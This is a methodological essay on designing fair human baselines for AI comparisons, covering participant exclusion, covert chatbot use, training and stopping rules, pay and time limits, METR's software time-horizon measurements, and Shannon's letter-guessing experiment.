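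Excluding people for low scores is riskier. Li and colleagues looked for implausibly fast answers and compared each person's accuracy with random guessing. They removed five people and recruited replacements until each group again had 12 members. Some low scorers may have been careless, but honest participants can also score close to chance on an unfamiliar task. Repeatedly replacing them raises the average, and the baseline no longer describes the group that was recruited. The safest course is to set the exclusion rules before collecting data and report the average with and without the exclusions.

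Language requirements should also depend on whom the claim is about. People who read English slowly will do badly at predicting English text, so including them would be a mistake if the claim is about fluent readers. If the claim is about all adults in a country, leaving them out makes the baseline too high.

Participants also exclude themselves by quitting. Suppose 20 people start a dull two-hour guessing game and 8 give up. The researcher reports the average score of the remaining 12, which is 70%. If those who left would have averaged 50%, the true average for the group is 62%. Those who stay may be more able or just more persistent, and the researcher can't tell which from their final scores. The researcher can check by comparing the early answers of those who left with the early answers of those who stayed. Liu and colleagues dropped two incomplete submissions and kept between 9 and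 13 people per task. In groups this small, losing one or two people can shift the average, particularly if they stopped because the task was too hard.

### Comparators who secretly use AI

If a participant pastes every question into a chatbot, the human baseline includes the chatbot's score. Suppose people average 50% on a task and a model gets 90%. If one participant in five copies the model's answers, the human average rises to 58%. Copying can distort the best individual score even more. One copier among 50 people raises the average by less than a point but can raise the top score to 90%. Copying also makes people's mistakes look like the model's, which can invalidate a study of whether the two make similar mistakes.

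The share of participants who appear to use AI varies widely by platform. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They recorded keystrokes, pasting and switches between browser tabs, and flagged people who appeared to have used AI for at least one free-text answer. In the basic version of the survey, they flagged 8% of respondents on Prolific and 84% on MTurk, although everyone had an approval rate above 98% on their platform. These figures are estimates because they had no independent proof of who had used AI. Most earlier estimates they cite fall between 20% and 45%.

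Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected free-text answers from crowd workers. Of these 100, 44 had seen answers they believed AI had written. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that some less experienced researchers had missed such answers. More than half of the 44 excluded the suspect answers, but about one in seven kept them without any special treatment. Nine of the 155 respondents said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey.

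Ordinary attention checks offer little protection against AI use, because language models pass them easily. When Xu and Malkin asked 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, they flagged nobody, down from four, but the drop could be chance. Disabling copy and paste on MTurk reduced AI use but lowered answer quality. Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes, which can reveal a long answer that appears all at once, and adding open-ended attention checks, which people and models tend to answer differently.

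They found no AI agents completing the survey on their own in a browser, but such agents were not yet widely available. When they tested agents from three companies, the agents often identified themselves as AI and declined to answer surveys meant for people. It is therefore worth asking respondents directly whether they are AI, though a determined cheat could instruct an agent to lie.

Recent human baselines differ in how strictly researchers restricted AI use. Li and colleagues banned chatbots and search engines in their written instructions but let people work at home in their own time. Xu and colleagues disabled copy and paste but allowed AI tools as long as participants didn't rely on them exclusively, so their baseline doesn't measure unaided performance. To check that participants followed their ban on AI, Liu and colleagues hired them through Upwork, a freelance platform whose work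 diary takes screenshots while people work. They also compared each submission by hand with answers from AI models.

Screenshots don't show whether a participant is also using a phone. For a short, simple task, the surest way to prevent this is to bring people into a room, supply the computers and collect their phones. This costs more per person than an online survey, but the expense is easier to justify when participants have to spend hours learning the task anyway.

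## Instructions, practice and when to stop training

How long participants practise a task can decide how they compare. The clearest example involves a chimpanzee instead of a model. *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (Inoue and Matsuzawa, 2007) tested a young chimpanzee called Ayumu and nine university students on the same touch screen. Five numerals between 1 and 9, such as 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9, appeared at scattered positions for a fraction of a second before white squares covered them. The player then had to touch the squares in ascending order of the numerals they hid. In the fastest version, the numerals stayed visible for 210 milliseconds, about the length of one eye movement, which was too short to look at them one by one. Ayumu got about 79% of these trials right, and all the students scored far lower. Inoue and Matsuzawa concluded that young chimpanzees remember numerals better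 than human adults do.

The researchers wrote that the test compared chimpanzees and humans under "exactly identical conditions". The screen, numerals and timing were the same, but the amount of practice was not. Each student did one session of 50 trials, while the chimpanzee Ayumu did ten sessions. Ayumu had also been learning the order of the numerals since the age of four, and had played an earlier version of the game, without the time limit, since about five. According to the research blog cogsci.nl, which cites the study's supplementary data, Ayumu practised four sessions a day, five or six days a week. At 50 trials a session, that is at least 1,000 trials a week.

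In Silberberg and Kearns (2009), *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, two people matched Ayumu's accuracy after practice at the same task. Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson then trained two students. According to Read, Manrique and Walker (2022), in *On the working memory of humans and great apes*, people who followed Ayumu's training protocol reached 90%, against Ayumu's 80%. The original claim kept circulating. Collins repeated it in a 2012 blog post, two years after Cook and Wilson had objected to it in *Science*, and corrected the post in *Humans 1, Chimps 0* (2024).

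Two trained people are enough to refute the claim that human adults can't do what Ayumu did, but not to show what a typical person could do after training or whether people need more practice than chimpanzees to get there. Practice can't be the whole explanation for Ayumu's score. Ayumu's mother, Ai, was the first chimpanzee to learn to label sets of objects with Arabic numerals and had years more experience with numerals than Ayumu, yet she scored below the students' average. Inoue and Matsuzawa add that viewing time hardly affected Ayumu's accuracy from the first session of the timed test onward. This suggests that Ayumu's advantage didn't come from the ten test sessions, but it doesn't rule out the long training before them.

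### What a larger group of players could do

In *The Chimp Challenge*, Roberts and Quillinan turned the task into an online game to find better human players. About 170 people played some 16,500 trials in a month. With five numerals shown for 210 milliseconds, 66 players averaged within 5% of Ayumu's score. With nine numerals, all players together succeeded in only 75 of 2,347 attempts (3%), and the best player succeeded in 18% of 174. Ayumu reportedly managed about 80% with eight numerals. Roberts and Quillinan concluded that people can do better than the nine students but still fall short of chimpanzees.

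The result for five numerals favours the players for two reasons. First, their five numerals were always 1 to 5, so they only had to remember where each one was. Ayumu's set could have gaps, so Ayumu also had to remember which numerals had appeared. In *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees*, Muramatsu and Matsuzawa (2023) trained Ayumu and five other chimpanzees on longer sequences and found that gaps make the task harder for chimpanzees too. Second, Roberts and Quillinan selected the 66 players because they had scored well. The median participant completed only 24 trials in total, so some of the 66 may have been lucky.

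Neither problem affects the result for nine numerals. When all nine appear, there can be no gaps, so the two versions are the same, and picking the best players can't explain a low score. But the players still had far less practice than Ayumu. The most persistent one completed 3,382 trials, which would have taken Ayumu about three weeks. In Roberts and Quillinan's analysis, players who had completed 1,000 more trials got about 11 percentage points more of the numerals right, although keen players may also have been better to begin with. It is therefore still unknown whether people could match Ayumu on eight or nine numerals after years of daily practice.

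### When practice builds a different skill

Training can also raise a score by changing how people do the task. The standard example is a man who trained on the digit-span task for two years. Ericsson, Chase and Faloon (1980), in *Acquisition of a Memory Skill*, report that he needed more than 230 hours of practice to reach 79 digits. He was a long-distance runner and learned to treat groups of digits as running times. For example, 3526 could become a race finished in 35 minutes and 26 seconds, which gave him one familiar thing to remember instead of four digits. Chase and Ericsson, in *A Mnemonic System for Digit Span*, describe how he kept refining this code and how he organised the groups in memory. After 18 months he had reached 70 digits and showed no sign of approaching a limit.

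Other experts get similar results as a by-product of their work. Chase and Ericsson note that experts at mental arithmetic generally have two or three times the normal digit span, and that skilled telegraph operators could run 15 to 20 words behind the Morse code they were receiving. These experts bypass the limits of short-term memory, which makes them appear to exceed those limits.

Whether the trained score still measures the same ability depends on how the researcher defined the ability. The runner's 79 digits are good evidence of how many digits a person can learn to repeat, but poor evidence of the capacity of short-term memory, because he was no longer relying on it in the usual way. A researcher can check for such a change by testing the trained person on different material. A code made of running times doesn't help with letters, so someone who can repeat 79 digits but only the usual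 number of letters has learned a method for digits and doesn't have a larger memory. Asking participants how they do the task takes less work and is often enough.

The same doubt applies to Ayumu. Read and colleagues question whether the numeral task measures working memory, partly because the white squares may not have erased the after-image that a bright numeral leaves on the retina. Two players could then both score 80%, one by remembering the numerals and the other by reading them off the after-image.

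Researchers can also teach the strategy. In *Mnemonic training for the acquisition of skilled digit memory*, two people with average memories learned to turn digits into historical dates or concrete nouns and imagine these along a familiar route. They practised on strings of 80 to 90 digits in a programme of 86 sessions. Such a baseline shows what people can achieve with the best method the researcher knows. It doesn't show how people approach the task without being taught, so it would be a bad choice for a study of whether a model makes human-like errors.

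For most unnatural tasks, researchers should teach participants everything about the interface and notation, such as how a text splits into tokens or what a probability scale means. This removes obstacles without changing the ability being measured. Participants should come up with their own strategy for the task. If researchers teach them one, the report should describe it as part of the training. Researchers should give participants tips about the particular test, for example that most of the passages come from legal contracts, only if the model gets them too.

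### From instructions to a final test

The instructions should state the goal, how scoring works, what to do when unsure and how to weigh speed against accuracy. Muramatsu and Matsuzawa asked six untrained adults to touch up to five visible numerals in ascending order. Only one person got everything right in the main comparison with the chimpanzees, but that person waited roughly 5 to 6 seconds before the first touch, while the others averaged about one second. The researchers left that person out of their analysis of response times. Instructions about speed might have made all six comparable.

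Participants then take a comprehension check, which asks a few questions about the rules before the scored part begins. In a probability task, the researcher might ask, "If you say 90% and the event doesn't happen, do you lose more points than if you had said 60%?" Unlike an attention check, this question tests whether participants have understood the rules. People who get it wrong can reread the instructions and try again, up to a limit set in advance. The researcher should report how many people never passed, since the baseline may exclude them.

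Participants first see three or four worked examples, each showing the correct answer to an item and why it is correct. At least one should be hard, so that people don't expect the task to be easier than it is. Participants then practise on the same kind of items as in the test. In most tasks they can see the right answer after each response. For probability estimates, they need feedback on many answers at once, because a single outcome is weak evidence of whether 70% was a good estimate.

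The hardest decision is when to stop training. A researcher who stops when the scores "look stable" can unintentionally stop early when the model is ahead and continue when it is behind. Researchers can avoid this by setting a plateau rule before the study starts. For example, training might end once the average score for the last two practice blocks is less than 2 percentage points above the average for the previous two, with a minimum of four blocks and a maximum of twelve.

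A rule like this needs a lot of data. Suppose a block has 50 items and a person's true accuracy is 60%. Their score on two blocks, or 100 items, has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/100), or 4.9 percentage points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of 6.9 points, so whether one person meets a 2-point threshold would depend mostly on chance. For the average of 20 people, the standard error falls to 6.9/√20, or about 1.5 points, so the rule is usable but still imprecise. Researchers can apply the rule to the group average in a pilot study, then give everyone in the main study the number of blocks that the pilot group needed.

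Some researchers instead train participants until they reach a fixed level. In one part of Muramatsu and Matsuzawa's training, the chimpanzees moved on to a longer sequence after they reached 90% in a session of 50 trials. This works well for checking that participants have mastered an easy step, but less well for deciding when to measure final ability, because people can reach the level by luck. Someone whose true accuracy is 85% has a 22% chance of scoring at least 90% in one such session, and a 71% chance of doing so at least once in five. The score in the session that ends training therefore tends to be higher than the person's true accuracy.

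For this reason, the baseline should come from a separate test with fresh items, after training has stopped. Fresh items also prevent people from scoring well by remembering the practice answers. If participants are tired after the training, the test should take place on another day.

A plateau doesn't prove that people have reached their limit. The runner improved as he refined his method, so someone whose score has been level for an hour might still improve a lot after finding a better method. The plateau rule supports only a claim such as "after 90 minutes of practice, the group was no longer improving quickly". Practice may also make little difference from the start, as happened when people guessed tokens in a study by Shlegeris and colleagues.

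### Reading a learning curve

In this example, which uses invented data, 20 people learn to guess the second half of a word from its first half and the preceding sentence. They practise in blocks of 50 items, about 10 minutes each, and see the right answer after every guess. Each block also contains five obvious items, which don't count towards the score.

| Block | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
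|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 31% | 42% | 49% | 54% | 57% | 59% | 60% | 60% | 61% |
| Obvious items | 74% | 90% | 97% | 98% | 98% | 99% | 98% | 99% | 98% |

After block 8, the last two blocks average 60% and the two before them 58%. The gain is exactly 2 points, so training continues under the plateau rule above. After block 9, the averages are 60.5% and 59.5%, a gain of 1 point, so training stops after about 90 minutes.

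In block 1, people missed a quarter of the obvious items, probably because many were still working out how to enter an answer or what counted as a correct one. By block 3 this problem had almost disappeared, but the average score kept rising, from 49% to 61%, so the later gain more likely reflects better guessing.

The researcher prepares two sets of test items so that the first-attempt and plateau scores are comparable. Half the participants take set A before practice and set B afterwards, and the other half take them in the opposite order, so any difference in difficulty between the sets cancels out. Participants get no feedback on either test. Suppose the group averages 29% before practice and 58% after it, slightly below the last practice scores. The last practice scores may be higher because training stopped during a good run under the stopping rule, or because some words had come up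 repeatedly in practice.

A model that scores 45% on the same items does better than people on their first attempt but worse than the same people an hour and a half later. The first-attempt score is the relevant one for a claim about how the model compares with the public on a task the public has never seen, while a claim that people lack the ability should be based on the plateau score. Publishing both scores, along with the whole curve and the hours of practice, lets readers see how much the comparison depends on training.

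Individual learning curves are worth publishing too, because averages can hide how people learn. If participants jump from 30% to 60% when they discover a trick, but do so at different times, the average will rise smoothly. A reader who saw only the average would think everyone was improving gradually, and would miss that some people still hadn't found the trick when training stopped.

### Giving people and models the same instructions

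Researchers can match instructions by giving one side more or the other side less. Lampinen gave language models the worked examples that people had already received. To compare people with chimpanzees, Muramatsu and Matsuzawa propose giving people no verbal instructions. People would have to work out the task from sounds and rewards, as the chimpanzees did, while researchers track their learning curves. This would make the training more similar, but adults would still have a lifetime of experience with numerals.

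Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022), in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, tested people under conditions close to those in which models worked. In their test, AmbiBench, a person or model labels sentences X or Y. Each sentence has two features that could determine the label. For example, "The duck is in the canyon" mentions both an animal and an outdoor location. In one experiment, the instructions replaced the relevant feature with "[category withheld]", and participants had to infer it from a series of 20 sentences, seeing the correct label after each guess.

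People received the same input as the models, with as little additional information as possible. They typed X or Y into a box instead of clicking on a button, because displayed options might have influenced them and the models had no buttons. The researchers also recruited a new person for every series, 96 people in all. A language model starts each prompt afresh, so people would have had an advantage if they could carry over what they had learned from one series to the next.

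In the pilot studies, the lack of guidance confused or frustrated participants, and some quit. The researchers then added a short introduction that told people to continue the pattern, explained that the next screen would show the correct answer, and warned that the pattern might not be obvious at first and that some information might be missing on purpose. People would get at least this much help in most experiments. Without it, a low score could have meant that participants didn't understand what they were being asked to do.

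The best model, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, significantly outperformed people in this experiment. But Tamkin and colleagues warn against calling it superhuman, since their participants came from a single population and may have been tired or distracted. The participants' main difficulty was probably working out the hidden rule, not operating the interface. In a separate experiment with clear instructions, another group labelled sentences perfectly in all but one of the six tasks.

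Another part of the study suggests that practice might have helped with that. The researchers gave an older model, davinci, further training on 272 series of this kind from four of the six tasks, then tested it on the other two. It caught up with text-davinci-002 and appeared to beat it on the first eight sentences of a series. Training on similar sentences without a hidden ambiguity made no difference. The models in this part of the study had practised this type of puzzle, but every person was solving their first. The human baseline is therefore a sound measure of people's first attempts, but it doesn't measure how well they would do on their tenth series.

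Giving people and the model identical text can also put the model at a disadvantage. Tamkin and colleagues used two layouts, one with questions and answers and one with arrows. The model T0++ often responded to the arrow layout with a noun instead of X or Y. If those responses count as errors, the score measures whether the model understood the format. It is risky, too, to guess how people would react to a vague or misleading prompt instead of testing them.

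The simplest way to match the model's preparation to the participants' is to record everything participants read or hear before and during the test, including the researcher's answers to their questions. This record then goes into the model's prompt, though researchers can leave out anything that concerns only the screen or keyboard. When participants have practised on 450 items and seen the answers, the prompt can include the same items and answers, provided the model's context window is long enough. Testing the model with no examples, a few and all 450 also produces a learning curve that readers can compare with the human one.

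### Preparing experts

Specialists already know their field, so they need less training, but they may be out of practice or unfamiliar with the particular problem. In *TasteVal*, each expert spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading and writing a short literature review before starting the task. These hours didn't count toward the 120 they had for the task.

During this period, the experts saw only a high-level summary of the problem. This restriction makes sense, because experts with the full task description could have spent the reading time planning experiments, which was the skill under test. The reading still gave them something the models didn't get in the same form. But the models had absorbed a great deal of research during training and could search the internet during the task, so this kind of preparation probably makes the comparison fairer. It would be harder to justify if the claim were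 that a model can replace an expert within a given number of hours, unless the reading time counted too.

Experts and models may use the same help to different degrees. Both could ask an AI assistant about the progress of a running experiment. All 24 experts did so, with a median of 28 questions each. Only 69% of the model runs included any questions, and the median among those was 4. A researcher who gives both sides the same tools should also report how much each side used them. Preparation time should be reported too, since an expert who read for 16 hours had four times as much as one who read for 4.

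## Setting pay and time limits

People who understand an unnatural task and have practised it may still not try very hard. Guessing the ends of words for two hours is dull, and nothing outside the experiment depends on the answers. Pay and time limits affect how hard people try, sometimes in ways the researcher didn't intend.

### How pay changes what people do

Flat pay gives everyone the same sum for finishing, so those who click through fastest earn the most per hour. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) gives the example of a study that paid £3.75 per person, which its researchers equated to £7.09 an hour, implying about 32 minutes of work. Someone who rushed and finished in 10 minutes would have earned £22.50 an hour.

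Hourly pay removes the reason to rush, but it rewards people for dawdling unless the researcher limits the paid hours. Neither scheme gives people any financial reason to be right.

An accuracy bonus works best when people believe that more effort will earn them more. A bonus for each correct answer keeps that true throughout the session. If the bonus depends on reaching 80% overall, someone who has fallen far behind has no reason to keep trying. Accuracy bonuses also make it more tempting to consult a chatbot. Bonuses for stated probabilities need a formula that rewards honest answers.

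Speed bonuses encourage people to guess quickly and skip hard items. Prizes for the top few participants motivate those who think they can win, but others may ignore them. People in contention may also gamble, because narrowly missing a prize pays no more than finishing last. Prizes therefore work better for finding the best performers than for measuring average performance.

Higher pay doesn't always raise scores. *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) reviewed 74 experiments and found that performance pay most often left average performance unchanged. It helped mainly on judgement tasks where extra effort produces better answers. A very small bonus can lower scores. In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini gave students 50 questions from an IQ-type test. Students averaged about 28 correct answers with no bonus, 23 with a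 bonus of a tenth of a shekel per correct answer, and between 34 and 35 with a bonus of one or three shekels.

Researchers rarely explain how they decide what to pay participants. Kaur and colleagues reviewed 97 studies in which crowd workers made decisions with help from AI. Of these, 83 mentioned a base payment, roughly half offered a bonus, and nine mentioned neither. Most gave no reason for the amount, though a few cited the minimum wage or the platform's recommendation. Kaur and colleagues also warn that money can replace the stakes of the decision as a participant's main motive. Tasks people do not naturally perform usually have no stakes of their own, so the payment matters even more.

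### METR's software baselines

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found out how much a payment scheme can distort a human score. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) wanted to express a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. They put together 170 tasks that took people from about a second up to 30 hours.

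For the longer tasks, METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity with an average of about five years of relevant experience. They worked in the same computing environment as the models while METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. METR paid them for up to eight hours per task, with bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other people.

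The researchers then fitted a curve to each model's results:

probability of success = σ(β(log h − log t)),

where t is the time people took on the task, h is the model's time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When t equals h, the expression inside it is zero and the probability is 50%.

Fitting the same curve to people gives a time horizon of about 90 minutes. Since METR paid for up to eight hours, one would expect about eight hours. OpenAI's o3, the best model in the paper, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that o3 could already handle longer software tasks than experienced professionals.

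Kwa and colleagues consider the human figure artificially low and attribute much of the shortfall to the incentives they set. They wanted successful attempts that they could time, so their pay scheme encouraged contractors to guess quickly or give up on a long task and earn more on others. Suppose each success earns a $100 bonus. An eight-hour task with a 40% chance of success is worth $5 an hour in expected bonuses, while a one-hour task with an 80% chance is worth $80 an hour. It therefore makes sense for a contractor to abandon the long task, even if they could have finished it.

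Other contractors failed because they lacked the expertise for a particular task, or stopped for no clear reason, perhaps because they were bored or interrupted. The scheme was reasonable for its original purpose of measuring how long people take when they succeed, but it was a poor way to measure how often they succeed.

For RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, METR instead told people to get the best score they could in eight hours, which gave them less reason to leave early. It then used the average score of those who had worked for seven to nine hours as the standard for models. People could use AI tools on these tasks, which may have raised their scores.

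### What to do with failed attempts

People made 558 attempts at the longer tasks and succeeded in 286. METR used only the successful attempts to calculate how long each task takes. This makes tasks look shorter than they are, because the people who would have needed the most time are the most likely to give up or run out of time.

Suppose five people try a task. Two finish, after 2 and 3 hours, and the other three stop without a solution after 4, 5 and 6 hours. METR's method takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is √(2 × 3), or about 2.4 hours. But three of the five people worked for at least 4 hours without finishing, so the typical person in this group needs more than 4 hours.

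Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive when a study ends, can use the failed attempts. If someone stops after 5 hours, the researcher records that this person needed more than 5. The simplest version assumes that the chance of finishing is the same in every hour. The estimated average time is then the total time worked divided by the number of successes, here 20/2 = 10 hours. With only two successes, this estimate is very uncertain, but 2.4 hours is plainly too short for the group.

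The calculation also assumes that people stop for reasons unrelated to how much longer they would have needed. This holds for someone who has to collect a child from school, but not for someone who stops because they can see that the task will take all day, so the estimate may still be too low. Someone who doesn't know the programming language might never finish, which is no evidence about how long a qualified person would take. Researchers should therefore ask people why they stopped. They should also keep wrong answers separate from unfinished work, since a person who submits a wrong answer after ten minutes may have guessed.

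Kwa and colleagues excluded failed attempts because many had causes that don't apply to models, and because measuring how success rises with time for every task would have required many more attempts. They acknowledge that the resulting bias is worst on the longest tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. The bias makes models look less capable, since a model that completes the task in the example gets credit for 2.4 hours of human work instead of closer to 10.

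ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that accounting for failed attempts raises models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. The estimated time horizons take to double, which measures the rate of progress, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that makes every task look too short by the same proportion lowers every model's horizon by that proportion and leaves the doubling time unchanged. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR assigned stronger people to harder tasks, which could distort the doubling time too.

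### Contractors and maintainers

How long a task takes also depends on what people know before they start. METR compared outside contractors with the staff who maintain one of its own code repositories. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Another took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113, and the contractor's version still needed changes before the maintainers could accept it. In the four comparisons for which METR had both times, contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long.

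Maintainers remember earlier bugs, and they know where to look and which fixes their organisation will accept. The contractors often had to learn the tools as well as the code. Four comparisons are too few to give a reliable ratio, but the gap is so large that the choice of comparison group clearly matters.

Models' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. For example, adding simple comments to ten files took a maintainer less than five minutes and a contractor about an hour and a half, and the models failed in all of roughly 30 runs. Going by the maintainer's time, the task was very easy and the models should have succeeded.

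Which human time to use as the baseline depends on the claim. A manager who wants to replace the code's maintainer with a model should compare the model with the maintainer's five minutes. A researcher who wants to know how well models handle unfamiliar code should use the contractor's time. On unnatural tasks, there is a similar difference between people who have practised until they stopped improving and first-time players.

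Asking people to estimate times doesn't avoid the problem. Annotators judged that four issues in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, would each take less than 15 minutes for an engineer who had spent a few hours learning the code. METR's contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes.

### How far to trust the time horizons

In a January 2026 note from METR, one of the paper's main authors wrote that many people overstate the precision of time horizon measurements. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The author added that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than METR's contractors, and that most of the longer tasks have estimated times instead of human baselines. The choice of average also affects the result. If two people take 1 hour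 and 4 hours, the geometric mean is 2 hours and the ordinary average is 2.5. On METR's data, the ordinary average would also be about 25% higher.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) adds that the suite had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and that the choice of tasks often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could complete in two hours. In May 2026, METR added a warning there that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

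The time a task takes people is also an uneven guide to how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may be partly because people need time to get started. Kwa and colleagues watched 50 recordings and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

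*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), published on 20 November 2026 with METR's latest measurements, found that public models are quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research and that their abilities are becoming harder to measure. In the 2025 paper, time horizons doubled about every seven months. At that pace, a correction of 28% to 47% for failed attempts would equal roughly two and a half to four months of progress. The correction matters more for estimating how long a task a particular model can handle.

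### What a time limit is for

METR's eight-hour limit mainly controlled costs. Such a limit should be long enough that few people reach it, and researchers should report how many did. If a third of participants are still working when time runs out, the score partly reflects the time limit. Limits on reading a long document can have the same effect.

Other researchers use a time limit to prevent people from working in a particular way. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed people photographs for about 60 to 70 milliseconds, followed by random patterns, and asked them to choose between two labels, such as cat and dog. Adversarial examples are pictures altered, often only slightly, so that an image-recognition model mislabels them. The researchers wanted to limit the slower processing in which the brain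 revises its first interpretation, because the models had no such step.

People made more mistakes on the altered photographs than on photographs with the same alteration added upside down, so the drop in accuracy depended on the particular pattern and not just on the loss of image quality. This is good evidence that people's first impressions share some weaknesses with the models, but not that such pictures fool people who can look as long as they like. The researchers were careful to put "time-limited" in the title.

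In *Humans Can Decipher Adversarial Images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) set no time limit. They showed people pictures that models had misidentified, including some that look like meaningless patterns, and asked them to guess which label the model had chosen. When the alternative was a random label, almost everyone picked the model's label more often than chance. The time limit wasn't the only difference from the earlier experiment, because people were predicting a model's answer instead of saying what they saw. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the data and ran new experiments. They found that agreement between people and models was much weaker and depended on which images were used and how the experiment was designed.

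A researcher can also measure time as the outcome, as METR does with its time horizons. METR's more recent pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave people eight hours of active working time to make a program run faster with help from one of two Anthropic models. Those with the newer model, Claude Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Claude Opus 4.6 reached in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. Such a comparison needs a fixed standard of quality, since anyone can finish sooner by doing worse work. A speed bonus makes sense here if it rewards only work that meets the standard and people can't swap a hard task for an easier one.

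### Choosing the limit and the pay

In this invented example, a researcher wants to test the claim that a model is better than people at solving grid puzzles shown as arrays of digits. People normally see such puzzles as coloured squares, so they need practice with the digits first. The researcher then runs a pilot in which 30 people each attempt 20 new puzzles, with no time limit on any puzzle. Participants earn $15 an hour for up to four hours, plus $1 for each correct solution.

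| Active minutes spent on a puzzle | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of puzzles solved by then | 9% | 24% | 46% | 61% | 65% | 67% | 68% |

The table shows how many of all the puzzles people had solved by each time. Comparing the accuracy of fast and slow answers instead would be a mistake. Hard puzzles take longer and produce more errors, so thinking longer would seem to make people less accurate.

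The time limit should depend on the claim being tested. The claim here is about ability, so the limit should barely lower people's scores, and a 16-minute limit lowers them by only one point. If the claim were that the model could replace a worker who has 4 minutes per puzzle, the limit should be 4 minutes. The model solves 62% of the puzzles, which is more than people solve in 4 minutes but less than they solve in 16. People who knew they had only 4 minutes would probably work faster than they did in the pilot, so the researcher would need to run a new test with that limit to get a fair score.

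Breaks should not count as working time. One person in the pilot appeared to take 41 minutes on a puzzle but spent 33 of them at lunch. A pause button that stops the clock and hides the puzzle prevents this error. Counting every idle minute as a break would be less accurate, because someone who stares at the grid without touching the mouse may be thinking. The researcher records both active and total time.

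Finally, the researcher checks whether pay affects the score by randomly assigning 100 new people in the main study to two equal groups. Both groups receive the same hourly pay, but one also gets $0.25 per correct solution and the other gets $1. The first group averages 59% and the second 66%. If scores within each group have a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of the difference is 15 × √(1/50 + 1/50), or 3 points, and the 95% confidence interval is about 1 to 13 points.

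The model's 62% would be above the smaller-bonus group's score but below the larger-bonus group's 66%. Since the claim is about ability, the researcher should use 66% as the baseline and test a third group at $2 to see whether scores are still rising. Raising the bonus from $0.25 to $1 cost only about $10 more per person. If the first two groups had scored about the same, the researcher could have concluded that the larger bonus made little difference, but not that everyone was trying their hardest.

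## Worked case: predicting the next token

Researchers have asked people to predict text since at least 1951 and have published human scores for letters, words and tokens. These scores are hard to compare because the experiments used different units, showed people different amounts of preceding text and scored guesses differently.

### Shannon's guessing game

Shannon (1951), in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, wanted to measure the entropy of English, the lowest log loss per letter that any predictor could achieve. He had no machine that came close to this limit, so he used a person, reasoning that every speaker has "an enormous knowledge of the statistics of the language".

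The main experiment had one subject and 100 short samples from a biography of Thomas Jefferson. Shannon reduced the text to 27 symbols, the letters and the space. The subject guessed the next symbol until they got it right. In a similar test, where the subject already knew roughly 100 letters of the text, the first guess was right 80 times out of 100.

Shannon's subject could consult a dictionary, a list of common words, and tables of how often single letters, pairs and triples occur. Shannon was trying to find out how predictable English is, so he wanted the best predictions a person could make. These aids suited that purpose but would be a strange choice for a baseline of ordinary readers.

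To get from guesses to bits, Shannon replaced each letter with the number of guesses it took. Suppose the subject had an identical twin who always guessed in the same order. The twin could recover the whole text from the numbers alone, so the numbers contain as much information as the text does. If qᵢ is the share of letters that took i guesses, the entropy H lies between two bounds:

Σ i(qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i ≤ H ≤ −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ.

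Suppose someone gets 80% of letters on the first guess, 10% on the second, 5% on the third and 5% on the fourth. The upper bound is

0.80 × 0.32 + 0.10 × 3.32 + 0.05 × 4.32 + 0.05 × 4.32 = 1.02 bits.

The lower bound comes from the most predictable text that could produce these shares. In such a text, the next letter would be certain 70% of the time, equally likely to be either of two letters 10% of the time, and equally likely to be any of four letters the remaining 20%. These cases have entropies of 0, 1 and 2 bits, so the lower bound is 0.10 × 1 + 0.20 × 2 = 0.50 bits.

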